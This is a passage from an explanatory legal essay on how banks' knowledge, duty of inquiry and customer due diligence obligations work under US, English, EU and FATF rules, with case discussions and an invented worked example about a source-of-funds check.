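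The instruction allowed jurors to find that SAIC had acted knowingly even if nobody there knew about both the nuclear contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. Tatel quoted an earlier Fourth Circuit warning about "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from people who might never have been in contact. Combining knowledge in this way could make a company liable for fraud when its departments had simply failed to talk to each other. The D.C. Circuit had already held, in *Saba v. Compagnie Nationale Air France* (1996), that several employees' careless acts cannot be combined to establish wrongful corporate intent.

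Bownes would reply that a company could escape liability by dividing up its knowledge. Tatel thought Congress had dealt with this problem in the False Claims Act by defining "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. A Senate committee had worried about "ostrich-like" conduct by corporate officers who insulate themselves from what their subordinates are doing. If a contractor's structure prevents it from learning that its claims are false, the government can try to prove that the company was deliberately ignorant or reckless, but if it can't prove either, the company is not liable.

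This seems a better way to deal with a company that keeps its employees apart so that nobody finds out too much, and it doesn't treat every company with several departments as if it had done the same. But it works only when the law punishes recklessness or deliberate ignorance. Under a statute that requires actual knowledge, a company that divided its work for ordinary reasons could escape liability even if its employees collectively knew the facts.

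Tatel also distinguished *Bank of New England* by saying that intent in that case had depended on specific employees. This is hard to reconcile with the 1987 jury instructions, which let jurors convict the bank for its indifference as an organisation without finding that any one employee had acted willfully. His distinction between the statutes is more convincing. Both decisions can stand because they come from different courts and concern different laws.

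Even Bownes's approach may not cover the case of the three employees at the shoe repairer's bank. It would allow a court to find that the bank knew the shoe repairer was depositing $18,000 a week, that his profile predicted $2,000, and that he was wiring money abroad. But willful blindness also requires a belief that the money is probably criminal, and combining what the three employees know does not supply a belief that none of them has formed. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if the bank had split up the work after an employee became worried, because the decision to do so would be evidence of deliberate avoidance.

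### The lower bar in civil cases

A regulator seeking a civil penalty has less to prove than a prosecutor, because reckless disregard or willful blindness is enough to make a BSA violation "willful". In footnote 13 of its 2026 order against Bank of America, FinCEN adds that the government need not show an improper motive or "bad purpose". The jury in the Bank of New England's criminal trial had been told that the meaning of "willfully" included a bad purpose.

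"Willful" therefore describes two different states of mind in the same statute. Bank of America admitted to willfulness only in the civil sense, so its admission establishes that it was at least reckless or willfully blind about its obligations, but not that it intended to break the law.

If a regulator had sought a civil penalty over McDonough's withdrawals under this standard, it could have argued that the bank ignored a serious and obvious risk that it was failing to report them. The memo and the employees' suspicions would have been strong evidence. The regulator would not have needed to settle whether Murphy deliberately did a good customer a favour, or to show the deliberate avoidance that *Global-Tech* requires for willful blindness.

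It is also easier to see how an organisation can be reckless than how it can hold a belief. In the SAIC case, Tatel wrote that jurors could look for recklessness in the company's "systems and structure" as well as in what its employees did. Suppose a bank's managers know that one clerk has to review 5,000 alerts a week, and leave him to it for three years. They may not know about any particular suspicious transaction, but they know that he is bound to miss some. Ordinary carelessness would not be enough to make the bank reckless, since Tatel noted that the courts equate reckless disregard under the False Claims Act with "aggravated gross negligence". The bank would have a better defence if the managers had reasonably believed that the clerk could cope.

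### Why defrauded investors usually lose

A civil penalty goes to the government, so people who have lost money to a bank's customer must bring their own claim. They often accuse the bank of aiding and abetting the fraud, which in many American states requires proof that the bank actually knew about the fraud.

R.J. Zayed's lawsuit against Associated Bank shows how difficult that can be. Between 2006 and 2009, five men in Minnesota ran a Ponzi scheme, taking more than $193 million from investors and returning only $49 million, all of it from newer investors' money. They told investors that the money would be held in separate accounts and invested through a Swiss currency firm, Crown Forex S.A. A court appointed Zayed as receiver to recover what he could for the victims, and he sued the bank in 2013.

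His case centred on Lien Sarles, an assistant vice president who had opened eight accounts for the scheme's companies. He opened one, for Crown Forex LLC, without proof that the company was registered in Minnesota, after receiving a registration application that he was told was being sent to the state. Sarles never followed up, and the company was never registered. One of the fraudsters also said that Sarles had attended a meeting about moving clients' money into separate accounts.

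The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, ruled for the bank in 2019. Under Minnesota law, Sarles or someone else at the bank had to know that the customers were doing wrong. Awareness of red flags, or even gross negligence, was not enough. Zayed's own expert agreed that nobody at the bank had put the information together and worked out that there was a Ponzi scheme. One of the fraudsters testified that Sarles "knew nothing about what was going on", and the bank's security officer attributed his conduct to "sloppy banking".

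Some of Zayed's evidence was weak. He argued that Sarles must have known because the fraudsters liked to quote lines about greed from *Wall Street* and *Boiler Room*. The court compared this to quoting *The Godfather*, which does not necessarily make someone a mobster.

More troubling evidence was that Swiss authorities had shut down Crown Forex S.A., the firm through which the money was supposedly being invested, but cash continued to flow through the American account. Zayed's expert said that proper due diligence would have revealed the shutdown. The court replied that there was no evidence that anyone at the bank had actually found out, so the bank's failure to look, which was the basis of the complaint, helped its defence.

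The legal research site Midpage summarises a dissent from the ruling that would have let a jury decide what to infer from the meetings, the missing documents, the transfers and Sarles's social ties with the fraudsters. These facts do seem open to more than one conclusion, although the direct testimony strongly favoured the bank. Money Laundering Watch (2019) describes the decision as one of many in which courts have rejected investors' claims based on a bank's failures to guard against money laundering.

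A regulator's finding doesn't necessarily help investors either. Ponzitracker's *Appeals Court Revives Receiver's Suit Against Bank* reports that Zayed's complaint mentioned a recent consent order over Associated Bank's failure to comply with the BSA. Such an order may show that a bank's checks were inadequate, but inadequate checks, if anything, make a bank less likely to have discovered a particular fraud.

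Zayed also had to prove that the bank gave the fraudsters substantial assistance, which under Minnesota law means more than routine professional services. The Eighth Circuit borrowed an argument the state's supreme court had made about accountants. If routine work counted, hardly any accountant with a dishonest client could avoid liability. A bank has far more customers than an accountant, so its risk of liability would be even greater. This is a reasonable argument for requiring more than an open account and a few transfers, but a less persuasive reason for ignoring warnings that a bank has already received.

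### When the bank's own questions become evidence

A bank that asks questions may give investors the evidence that Zayed lacked. According to Mintz's *When Banks Face Ponzi Scheme Liability* (2026), a federal court in Washington State refused to dismiss a claim against Columbia Bank over iCap, a property investment business. A bankruptcy court had found that iCap was a Ponzi scheme that raised about $230 million from more than 1,800 investors.

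Columbia had classified iCap's accounts as high risk and carried out at least 17 enhanced due diligence reviews. The complaint alleged that the bank had records identifying investors' money and could see it being mixed and moved to personal accounts, but kept processing transactions. The court held that these allegations, if true, could establish actual knowledge. The investors' representatives still have to prove the allegations, and Mintz, a law firm that represents financial companies, calls the ruling an outlier.

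Mintz contrasts it with a 2020 decision in New York, where investors based their case largely on the conduct of a branch manager. The manager had allegedly misstated account balances, released holds on money and accepted a personal loan from the people running the scheme. The court dismissed the claims against both banks where the manager had worked. The complaint alleged a lot of suspicious behaviour and an internal investigation, but not that either bank had discovered the fraud.

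These cases give banks an incentive not to investigate, because a bank may be safer from investors' lawsuits if it never learns enough to recognise a fraud. Columbia might have had a stronger defence if it had carried out no reviews at all. But a bank that avoided reviews for this reason would breach its duty to inquire, and FinCEN could penalise it without showing that it knew about any fraud. Columbia could also have reduced its exposure by closing the accounts once its reviews revealed what the complaint alleges they did.

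### The English duty not to pay

In England, a bank's own customer may have a better claim than an American investor, because the bank owes its customer duties under their contract. If someone authorised to operate an account tries to steal from it, the bank may have to stop the payment and ask questions.

This is often called the Quincecare duty, after *Barclays Bank plc v Quincecare Ltd* (1988). Quincecare had borrowed money from Barclays to buy four chemist's shops. Its chairman, Harry Stiller, told the bank to send the money to a firm of solicitors, then had the solicitors transfer it to the United States, where he stole it. Barclays sued Quincecare for repayment, and Quincecare argued that the bank should not have sent the money.

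Mr Justice Steyn held that a bank must not carry out an order while it is "put on inquiry", meaning it has reasonable grounds, even without proof, to believe that the order is an attempt to misappropriate the customer's money. The bank won, however, because it had no reason to doubt Stiller's honesty.

The threshold is lower than the belief in a high probability that American courts require for willful blindness. In *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1989), a case about a solicitor who gambled with money from his firm's client account, Lord Justice Parker asked whether a reasonable and honest banker would have seen a serious or real possibility of fraud, even if fraud was not probable. But the trial judge had accepted that a bank need not "act as an amateur detective", and that mere unease does not justify refusing to pay.

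In *Singularis Holdings Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd*, a judge found in 2017 that Daiwa, an investment bank, was liable for breaching the duty. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Singularis Holdings Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd* (2019) explains that Singularis managed the personal assets of Maan Al Sanea, its only shareholder and the only person who could sign for its accounts. In June 2009 Daiwa was holding $204 million for Singularis. Al Sanea told the bank to pay the money to third parties, which left Singularis unable to pay its creditors.

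On 5 June Daiwa's head of compliance had emailed colleagues about the well-publicised problems of Al Sanea's business group and urged caution over payments, as RPC's *Bank liable for breach of Quincecare duty* recounts. The judge found "many obvious, even glaring, signs" of fraud, according to CMS's *Supreme Court unanimously dismisses appeal in Singularis v Daiwa*. The claim that Daiwa had dishonestly assisted Al Sanea failed because its employees had not been dishonest, but the negligence claim succeeded, with a 25% deduction for Singularis's own share of the fault.

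The problem at Daiwa resembled the one that worried Bownes. McCann FitzGerald's *Handling Client Monies?* notes that senior managers knew many relevant facts that the people making the payments did not necessarily know. The judge described a dysfunctional structure in which "everyone assumes that someone else is dealing with investigating the disputed payments". The question was what an ordinary prudent banker would have done, so she did not need to combine the employees' knowledge into a guilty mind. Under that standard, a bank is negligent if it divides its work so badly that nobody follows up a warning.

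Daiwa appealed, arguing that Singularis was effectively a one-man company and that Al Sanea's fraud was therefore the company's own. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2019. Lady Hale held that whether a director's knowledge counts as the company's depends on why a court is asking. The Quincecare duty was meant to protect the company from a trusted agent like Al Sanea, and it would have been useless if his fraud were treated as the company's.

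### When the customer gives the order

The Court of Appeal later thought a similar duty might protect customers whom fraudsters trick into making payments themselves, but Lord Leggatt (2023) rejected that extension in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*.

Fiona Philipp and her husband Robin received calls from a man who claimed to be helping to investigate fraud at another bank. He persuaded them to move their savings to "safe accounts" and not to cooperate with a police officer who visited to warn them. In March 2018 Mrs Philipp went to a Barclays branch twice with her husband and sent a total of £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her before each transfer, and she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead.

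Mrs Philipp argued that the bank should have stopped the payments because it had reasonable grounds to believe that she was being defrauded. Leggatt held that a bank must normally carry out its customer's clear instructions promptly, and that it is not the bank's job to judge whether they are wise. The duty to take reasonable care applies when there is doubt about what the customer has ordered or how to carry it out. There was no doubt about what Mrs Philipp had ordered, because she intended to send the money even though she was mistaken about where it was going.

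Leggatt kept the duty in cases like Quincecare but gave a different reason for it. Steyn had treated Stiller's order as valid and then tried to balance efficient banking against fraud prevention. Leggatt thought Parliament should do that balancing. He reasoned that nobody authorises an agent to rob them, so a dishonest agent's order is not really the customer's. A bank may still rely on the agent's apparent authority, which is the authority the customer has led the bank to believe the agent has. But it loses this protection if it has reason to believe that the agent lacks authority and does not make reasonable inquiries.

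The new explanation makes it easier for a company whose director has stolen from it to claim against its bank. If the order was unauthorised and the bank paid without making inquiries it should have made, it cannot debit the company's account. The company can recover the money without proving that inquiries would have exposed the theft. Mrs Philipp, however, had given the order herself, so there was no agent whose authority the bank needed to check. An Act passed shortly before the judgment required a scheme to reimburse some victims of the kind of fraud she suffered, but it did not cover international payments like hers.

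Even when an agent gives the order, a bank has a duty to ask only if something triggers it. Bergson (2026), in *Tacking fraud*, emphasises that the English cases impose no general duty on banks to investigate instructions. He cites *Giwa v JNFX Ltd* (2025), in which the Court of Appeal held that a person dealing with an agent needs to make inquiries only if he has reason to believe that the agent lacks authority. Bergson was one of Barclays's barristers in *Philipp*, but the cases he discusses support his reading.

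He considers the objection that this distinction means little, since courts decide whether a bank was on inquiry partly by asking what a reasonable bank would have investigated. He answers that the bank must already have information that calls for an explanation. In a related case about banks that receive stolen money, Lord Sumption took into account what a bank would know if it reasonably understood the information it had. A bank may therefore be liable for failing to see the significance of its own files, but may not be liable for never collecting the information. This is close to the difference between having reason to suspect and being negligent.

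The table compares these claims with the criminal and regulatory cases.

| Who is bringing the case | What they must show about the bank's state of mind | Is not asking enough? |
|---|---|---|
| US prosecutors, for failing to report cash (*Bank of New England*) | Knowledge of the reporting rule and a willful failure to follow it. Flagrant organisational indifference can show willfulness. | Yes, if it amounts to flagrant indifference. |
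| The US government, for false claims (*SAIC*) | Actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard, without relying on collective knowledge. | Only if it was deliberate or reckless. |
| FinCEN, for a civil penalty for willful BSA violations | Reckless disregard or willful blindness. No bad purpose is necessary. | Yes, if the bank disregarded a serious and obvious risk of breaking its obligations. |
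| A receiver for defrauded investors under Minnesota law (*Zayed*) | Actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, as well as substantial assistance. | No. |
| An English customer whose agent stole from its account (*Singularis*) | Reasonable grounds to believe that the agent was trying to defraud the customer. | Yes, once the bank is on inquiry. |
| An English customer whom a fraudster tricked into paying (*Philipp*) | No state of mind is enough under the Quincecare duty, because it does not apply. | No, if the customer's instructions were clear. |

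## The rules that require banks to ask, and when they must ask more

An English bank may defeat a customer's claim by showing that it never collected the information that would have made it suspicious. Regulators have tried to prevent that kind of excuse by making banks collect information about every customer, including those nobody has reason to doubt. The duty starts when someone opens an account and has to show who they are.

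American banks have had this duty in its present form since May 2018, when FinCEN's 2016 Customer Due Diligence Rule took effect. Before then, according to FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), banks did not have to know who owned the companies they served, so criminals and corrupt officials could bank anonymously through a company.

### Four things a bank has to find out

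FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists four elements that a bank's written procedures must cover.

A bank must identify each customer and verify the customer's identity. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision recommends relying on the documents that are hardest to forge or obtain illicitly. It also says a bank should generally finish this check before carrying out any transactions, whereas American banks may finish it within a reasonable time after opening the account.

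If the customer is a company, the bank must find out who owns or controls it. In the United States, the bank must identify everyone who owns 25% or more of the company, plus one person who controls it, such as its chief executive. Suppose the shoe repairer turns his shop into a company and splits it equally with four cousins. Each of them owns 20%, so the bank has to identify only the person who runs the business. One of the cousins could be a drug dealer and not appear on the form.

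The bank then verifies that the people on the form are who they claim to be. It does not usually have to prove that they own the company, and may take the company's word for that unless the bank knows of facts that make the information doubtful. A launderer could therefore list a cousin as the owner, and the cousin would pass the identity check with a genuine passport. The Basel Committee is stricter and advises banks not to rely solely on a customer's written declaration of ownership.

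The bank must also understand the nature and purpose of the relationship, which means learning what the customer wants the account for and what activity to expect. It uses the answers to build a risk profile. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* suggests considering the customer's type of business, the products he uses and where he operates, and notes that his expected activity can be a key factor. For example, cash deposits of $18,000 a week would be unremarkable for a supermarket.

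Finally, the bank has to monitor the relationship to see whether the customer's activity still makes sense. The shoe repairer's bank failed at this stage. Banks must look for suspicious transactions and, depending on the risk, keep their information about the customer up to date. The Basel Committee expects most banks to need software for monitoring, and wants the software to cover every account.

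### Why the bank needs an explanation

Monitoring leads to the American suspicious-transaction rule, which is available online as eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any one of the following:

- The money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise money that does.
- The customer has arranged the transaction to evade the BSA's requirements.
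- The transaction has no business or apparent lawful purpose, or is not the sort this customer would normally make, and the bank has examined the available facts and still "knows of no reasonable explanation" for it.

The last of these reverses the usual effect of ignorance. Macias escaped his conspiracy conviction because prosecutors couldn't show that he knew, or had avoided learning, what the cartel smuggled. Under the reporting rule, however, a bank must report a customer's strange behavior unless it knows of an innocent explanation.

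If the shoe repairer's bank asks about the $18,000, he may produce receipts for his father's watches, which would give the bank a reasonable explanation. If it never asks, it has no explanation for an unusual transaction and must report him. A bank that neither asks nor reports breaks the rule, even if the watches do explain the money.

The teller might guess that the owner has inherited something, but that would not count as knowing it. The version of the rule that FinCEN proposed in 1995 did not include the words about examining the facts. FinCEN added them in the final text, and its *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (1996) explains that a bank can know of an explanation only if it has looked at the available facts, including the background and possible purpose of the transaction.

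Some banks and their trade associations had objected to the phrase "reason to suspect" in the proposal because it would attribute suspicion to a bank that had not formed any. FinCEN kept the phrase, saying it was meant to bring "a concept of due diligence" into reporting. Others did not want to report transactions that they could not definitely link to wrongdoing. FinCEN replied that money laundering, unlike many crimes, consists of steps that look lawful, such as opening an account or wiring funds. A skilled launderer also spreads the steps among several banks so that none of them sees the whole scheme.

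FinCEN's reply is persuasive, because a bank that waited for evidence of a crime would rarely report anything. But under the rule, banks inevitably report honest people who do something odd with their money, and those people may never find out.

The rule does not explicitly require the bank to question the customer. A bank could comply by searching only its own files, finding no explanation and sending in a report, even if one conversation might have cleared the customer. It is debatable whether facts that a bank could learn with a phone call count as "available". In practice, a bank that wants to rely on an explanation will usually have to get it from the customer.

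An explanation also may not be enough, because only the third item on the list mentions a reasonable explanation. The watches would explain where the shoe repairer's money came from, but not why he brought it in $9,000 at a time, just below the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash, unless each watch sold for about that much. The bank might still have reason to suspect structuring, which falls under the second item.

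A question can be useful even when the customer gives a poor answer. FinCEN advised banks in 1996 to report a customer who refuses to provide information needed for their records, gives information the bank finds to be false, or cancels a transaction on learning that the bank will report it. The shoe repairer might say nothing incriminating but still give the bank reason for suspicion by taking back half the cash he had put on the counter.

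Some bankers worry that asking questions will alert the customer to a SAR, which they must keep secret. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a joint statement by American regulators on 2 September 2026 confirms that a bank may ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the funds, provided it doesn't reveal that it has filed a report. The law already allowed this, so confidentiality did not justify the teller's failure to ask.

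A bank has 30 days to report suspicious activity, counted from when it first detects facts that may justify a report rather than from the transaction. It gets up to 30 more days if it has no suspect. A bank that detects those facts late therefore has a later deadline. But FinCEN said in 1996 that it would generally consider what a bank's failure to report indicates about its compliance systems, so a bank that takes a year to notice something obvious could still be faulted for those systems.

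FinCEN let banks continue not looking in one place, customers' safe deposit boxes. Banks told FinCEN that their staff made a point of not interfering with what customers did in the boxes. FinCEN decided that the boxes featured in laundering too rarely to justify overturning this custom, so using one does not by itself count as a transaction under the rule. If a bank opens a box under its normal procedures and finds something alarming, it may report it voluntarily.

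### When a bank must ask more

Banks can't investigate every customer in depth, so the rules reserve enhanced due diligence (EDD) for higher-risk cases, such as a dictator's son-in-law. The Basel Committee expects a senior manager to approve relationships with these customers, which makes it harder for a salesman to accept a profitable client without proper checks. The bank also typically asks for evidence of the customer's source of funds or source of wealth, such as a contract for the sale of a house, and monitors the account more closely afterwards.

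Some triggers depend on who the customer is. A politically exposed person (PEP) is someone who holds or has held a prominent public position, such as a minister, a senior judge or a general. A PEP may be able to take bribes or steal public money, and the bank can compare a PEP's deposits with their official salary. If a minister who earns $60,000 a year wants to deposit $4 million, the bank needs to know where the money came from. Banks generally treat PEPs' close relatives and associates the same way.

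The Basel Committee states that enhanced due diligence (EDD) is required for foreign politically exposed persons (PEPs), but American law is narrower. A federal regulation requires extra scrutiny of senior foreign political figures who have private banking accounts, which are personally managed accounts for foreigners that require a minimum deposit of $1 million. American law has no general rule for PEPs with ordinary accounts, as regulators confirmed in a joint statement in 2020. A foreign minister with a modest current account in Miami would face EDD only if the bank judged him to be a higher risk.

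A bank must also ask more when it provides a correspondent account, which another bank uses to make payments abroad. A bank in Paraguay, for example, may need an account in New York to send dollars for its customers. The New York bank handles the payments but never meets the people who order them, so it depends on the Paraguayan bank to have asked the right questions. It must therefore find out about the Paraguayan bank, including how well that bank guards against money laundering.

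American law requires banks to carry out due diligence on all correspondent accounts they hold for foreign banks, and enhanced due diligence (EDD) on some of them, such as accounts for banks with offshore licences. When EDD applies, the American bank must take reasonable steps to find out whether other foreign banks are sending payments through the account, since those banks' customers would be one step further removed from it. It may not open an account for a shell bank, which has no physical presence in any country and belongs to no supervised banking group.

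Links to high-risk countries can also trigger enhanced due diligence. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards on money laundering, publishes a short list of countries with serious failings in their controls and calls on its members to apply enhanced checks to business with them. North Korea and Iran have been on the list for years. Even an honest customer can face these checks because of where he lives.

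The remaining trigger depends on what the customer does. Under the FATF's standards, banks should examine the background and purpose of transactions that are complex, unusually large or part of an unusual pattern, and that have no apparent economic or lawful purpose. The shoe repairer holds no public office and has never lived abroad, but his deposits could trigger this rule. His bank would then have to ask why his cash takings had risen ninefold, and decide whether the answer was good enough. This trigger works only if the bank is monitoring the account, because otherwise nobody will notice the unusual activity.

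Banks are not supposed to use enhanced due diligence as a pretext for refusing customers. FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* tells American examiners that no type of customer automatically presents a higher risk. The Basel Committee allows simpler checks where the risk is low and the law permits them, and warns banks against policies so strict that they shut out ordinary people, especially the poor.

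### International, British and European rules

Much of this comes from Recommendation 10 of the FATF, which expects countries to put it into their own law. Its four due diligence measures closely resemble FinCEN's. Banks should apply them when they take on a customer, when they carry out a large one-off transaction for someone without an account, and whenever they suspect money laundering or doubt what a customer has told them about his identity.

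Recommendation 10 also covers customers who won't answer a bank's questions. A bank that can't complete its checks should refuse to open the account or carry out the transaction, end any existing relationship, and consider making a report. The American reporting rule does less to stop suspicious money from moving. When FinCEN introduced it in 1996, the Treasury let banks decide whether to close an account after reporting its owner, unless an authorised official instructed them in writing.

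The FATF makes an exception when a bank already suspects laundering and reasonably believes that its questions would tip off the customer. The bank may then skip the questions and file a report instead.

The UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 turn these standards into legal duties, and a bank must be able to show its supervisor that its checks were sufficient for the risk. The regulations require enhanced due diligence for politically exposed persons (PEPs), correspondent relationships and customers in high-risk countries. Since January 2024, banks have had to start by assuming that UK PEPs are less risky than foreign ones, and to check them less intensively unless something else raises the risk.

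Parliament has had trouble deciding which transactions should trigger EDD. The original regulations required it when a transaction had no apparent economic or legal purpose and was either complex and unusually large or part of an unusual pattern. An amendment that took effect in January 2020 made any one of these features sufficient. Read literally, this required EDD for many ordinary corporate deals simply because they are complex. In September 2025 the Treasury published a draft amendment that would replace "complex" with "unusually complex".

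EU Regulation 2024/1624 will bind banks directly from 10 July 2027, whereas earlier EU rules were mostly directives, which each country had to write into its own law. The regulation is also more specific about what banks must ask. To understand the purpose of a relationship, a bank must obtain information, where necessary, about the expected amounts, the source and destination of the funds, and the customer's occupation or business. It must also examine where the money came from and where it is going in any transaction that is complex, unusually large, part of an unusual pattern or without an apparent economic or lawful purpose.

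| Rules | Who counts as owning a company | How often the bank must update its information |
|---|---|---|
| FATF Recommendation 10 | No fixed share, though the FATF gives 25% as an example of a threshold | No fixed interval, with particular attention to higher-risk customers |
| UK regulations of 2017 | Anyone with more than 25% | At appropriate times, depending on the risk, and when the customer's circumstances change |
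| EU Regulation 2024/1624 | Anyone with 25% or more | At least once a year for higher-risk customers and every five years for others |
| US rules | Anyone with 25% or more | Depending on the risk, with no fixed interval |

All four sets of rules also cover people who control a company without owning much of it. The ownership thresholds still matter in borderline cases. If four partners each own exactly a quarter of a shoe-repair company, an American bank must identify them all, while a British bank may not have to treat any of them as an owner based on their shares alone.

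The EU's fixed review intervals address a weakness in rules that depend on risk. A bank that rates a customer as low risk has less reason to check him again, so it may never discover that the rating was wrong. A five-year deadline requires the bank to check anyway, but it also means reviewing many low-risk customers whose circumstances haven't changed.

### What changed in the United States in 2026

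The United States, by contrast, has been loosening its requirements. Under the 2016 rule, a bank had to identify and verify a company's owners each time the company opened an account, even if it had opened another earlier that day. FinCEN relaxed this a little in 2018, but banks still complained that they were repeatedly collecting the same information for no benefit.

On 13 February 2026, FinCEN granted them relief. A bank now has to check a company's owners on only three occasions:

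- when the company first opens an account with the bank
- when the bank knows of facts that would reasonably call its existing information into question
- when the bank's own risk-based procedures for ongoing due diligence require it.

If its procedures call for a new check, the bank can rely on the old information as long as the customer confirms, even orally, that it is still correct. The bank must keep a record of the confirmation. FinCEN still lets banks check at every new account, and they must still monitor customers and report suspicious transactions.

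The change matters little when a company opens three accounts in an afternoon, but it matters more when years pass between accounts. Suppose the shoe repairer sells his company to a drug dealer, who later opens a second account in its name. Under the old rule, the bank would have had to ask about the owners even if nobody there had noticed the sale. The dealer could have lied, but someone would have had to certify the false answer. Now the bank might not ask unless it learns something that casts doubt on its records or its own procedures require it to ask.

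The bank may also be less likely to learn of the sale, because the August 2026 rule ended ownership reporting by American companies and left the bank with no government database to check the company's answers against. A mismatch between the answers and the database could have been the sort of fact that calls for a new check. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on 14 August. Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they have to name only their non-American owners.

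FinCEN's proposal of 17 November 2026 would write the February relief into the due diligence rule. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026) notes that Congress ordered a revision of the rule in 2020, but the proposal also responds to a 2026 executive order by President Trump that links illicit finance to illegal immigration. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes two further changes. The rule would confirm that banks may ask about a beneficial owner's immigration status and authorisation to work where other risk factors justify it. It would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number, which the tax authorities issue to people who can't get a Social Security number, as a substitute for one.

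Under the proposal, banks would thus ask some questions about ownership less often but be encouraged to ask others that are less related to who controls the company. The FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits and supervises many banks, welcomed the proposal as a way for banks to concentrate on the greatest threats. WilmerHale advises caution because Congress, state authorities or a future administration might question a bank's reasons for asking about immigration. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, and the 2016 rule and the February relief remain in force until FinCEN adopts a final rule.

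In April 2026 FinCEN proposed what its *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) calls a fundamental reform of the requirements for banks' anti-money-laundering programs. Three other agencies made a matching proposal for the banks they supervise, and the Federal Reserve followed on 7 July. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*, ongoing due diligence would still be part of a bank's internal controls, but banks would direct more attention to higher-risk customers and less to the rest.

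The proposals distinguish between establishing a program, which means setting up suitable policies and controls, and maintaining it, which means carrying them out. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) explains that regulators could act against a bank for maintaining its program poorly only if its failures were "significant or systemic". Banking regulators would also have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice before taking significant supervisory action. Mondaq's *Modernizing AML/CFT* reports that FinCEN, in deciding whether to bring a case, could give a bank credit for using innovative technology or helping law enforcement.

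Comments on the April proposals closed on 9 June. On 26 October 2026, Morrison Foerster still described the April and July rules as proposals, so banks could not yet rely on the higher threshold.

If the rules become final, a regulator would probably not be able to penalise the shoe repairer's bank for poor maintenance of its program because one teller had failed to ask one customer about his cash. The regulator would have a much stronger case if the bank had never compared any shop's deposits with the shop's profile. Both failures would look the same in a single account, so the regulator would have to examine many others to tell them apart.

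## How a bank checks where money came from

When an account stops matching its profile, the bank has to find out why. The law leaves most of the details to banks, so they rely heavily on guidance. The main British text is *Prevention of money laundering/combating terrorist financing* (2023), by the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG), a body of financial trade associations. It sets expectations for banks but allows them some discretion in meeting them. American banks have the FFIEC's manual for examiners. The *Wolfsberg Source of Wealth and Source of Funds FAQs* deal most directly with where money came from, but the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, wrote them mainly for banks with wealthy clients.

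The following case is invented. An engineer in Leeds has used the same current account for 12 years. Her employer pays in £3,000 a month after tax, and her balance has never gone above £9,000. Then £210,000 arrives from an account in her name at another bank.

### Before anyone asks the customer

The inquiry depends on what bank staff recorded as the purpose of the engineer's account when they opened it 12 years earlier. They probably didn't ask much. FFIEC's *Customer Due Diligence* says a bank can often infer the purpose of a low-risk customer's account from the types of customer and account. Her profile might read "salary in, household bills out", and £210,000 is nearly six years of her salary.

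At a large bank, software is usually the first to flag an unusual payment. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* describes systems that apply fixed rules, such as selecting every payment above a certain size, and others that compare an account with its own history or with similar customers' accounts. The FFIEC warns against relying on history alone, because an account that has always been odd will look normal. Its example is a check-cashing shop that keeps depositing large amounts of cash, when such a business should be withdrawing cash to pay its customers.

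An alert does not mean that the bank suspects anything. JMLSG points out that British retail banks handle many millions of transactions a week and that any one of them is very unlikely to involve the proceeds of crime. The FFIEC lists property sales, inheritances and gifts among the legitimate events that can make an account look unusual. American regulators say in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that cash deposits close to the $10,000 reporting threshold oblige a bank to file a SAR only if it also has some reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the threshold.

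For the same reason, the American 30-day period for filing a SAR begins once someone has reviewed the transaction and determined that it is suspicious, not when the software flags it, according to the FFIEC. Elsewhere in the same chapter, however, the FFIEC says the period begins when the bank "knows or has reason to suspect", which could be earlier. A bank that left an alert unread for three months could not safely rely on the later starting point, since the FFIEC also expects the review to take a reasonable time.

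An investigator, usually in a compliance or operations team, starts with the bank's own records, reading the account history and the customer's file. She may also search the internet for news about the engineer, and she can buy a copy of a property's title from the Land Registry for a few pounds.

The investigator sees that the money came from another bank, which had its own duty to check the engineer. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision thinks this gives "some comfort" but does not replace the second bank's own checks. The first bank might have asked her to close her account because it was worried about her money.

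If the file does not explain the payment, someone has to contact the customer. A private bank would normally leave this to her relationship manager, the employee who looks after her account. Most retail customers don't have one, so the engineer will probably get a call from a branch or a message in her banking app. The Basel Committee calls the staff who deal with customers the first line of defence. The second line includes the anti-money-laundering officer, who checks that those staff do their job properly, and the third is internal audit, which periodically tests the whole system.

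### An answer that adds up

The bank asks the engineer where the £210,000 came from. She replies that she has moved in with her partner and sold her flat for £310,000. The investigator asks for the completion statement, the account that a solicitor draws up at the end of a sale. It shows that £180,000 paid off the mortgage and £6,000 went on fees.

£310,000 − £180,000 − £6,000 = £124,000

The sale therefore explains £124,000 of the deposit and leaves £86,000 unexplained. The engineer says the rest is savings. She takes home £36,000 a year and has put aside about 20% of it for 12 years.

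20% × £36,000 × 12 = £86,400

A busy investigator might close the alert at this point, because the answer fits the gap almost exactly. The answer is plausible, which the Wolfsberg Group takes to mean reasonable given her overall wealth and what else the bank knows about her. But nobody has corroborated it, which would require information from a source independent of the customer.

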